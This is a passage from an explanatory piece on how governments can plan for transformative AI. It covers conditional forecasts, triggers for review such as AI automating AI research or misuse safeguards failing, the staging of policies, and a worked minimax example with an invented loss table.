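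### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions that officials can act on, such as how AI timelines would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. Officials need a causal answer because they want to know what their decision would do. Sarma and colleagues also recommend naming triggers, which are observable events that would make a government reassess its plans. A government should have triggers for both the arrival of transformative AI and its outcome.

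For arrival, they suggest watching whether AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or whether AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a late arrival. For the outcome, a government could watch whether existing safeguards still work, such as those that stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. If those safeguards stopped working, the government would need better ones or limits on the model, even if its forecast of arrival hadn't changed.

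Triggers are hard to word well. Redwood Research's estimates suggest that present systems may already manage a software project of several weeks if the results are easy to check, but not in ordinary company work. Officials could therefore argue for months about whether a trigger based on such projects has been met. Sarma and colleagues also caution against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. A reasonable compromise is for the government to commit to a review within a month of the trigger, without deciding the review's conclusion beforehand.

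Different policies should also take effect at different times. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should take effect when a dangerous capability first appears, even before a company releases the model. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments have to set up the programs beforehand because that takes years.

### Planning without precise probabilities

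Officials may not need exact probabilities. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should treat AI forecasts similarly. They suggest that planners choose plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and that governments are not adequately prepared for, then look for measures that work reasonably well in all of them.

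Suppose that transformative AI is about to arrive and a government has three options. The invented figures are losses, so lower is better.

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing safeguards | 10 | 80 |
| Halt the leading systems | 50 | 20 |
| Audit them and prepare to halt them | 20 | 35 |

The largest loss from auditing and preparing is 35, compared with 50 for halting the systems and 80 for relying on the safeguards, though it isn't the best choice in either column. A planner who wants to avoid the worst losses can choose it without estimating how likely the safeguards are to fail.

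Planners still need rough probabilities, if only to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. Otherwise, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, fear of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of spending or regulation. Excessive caution does harm that is easy to miss, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

In the example, auditing and preparing has the lowest expected loss if the chance that the safeguards fail is between about 18% and 67%. An official who puts that chance at 25% and another who puts it at 60% can therefore support the same plan. If tests then showed that the safeguards were very likely to fail, both should switch to halting the systems.
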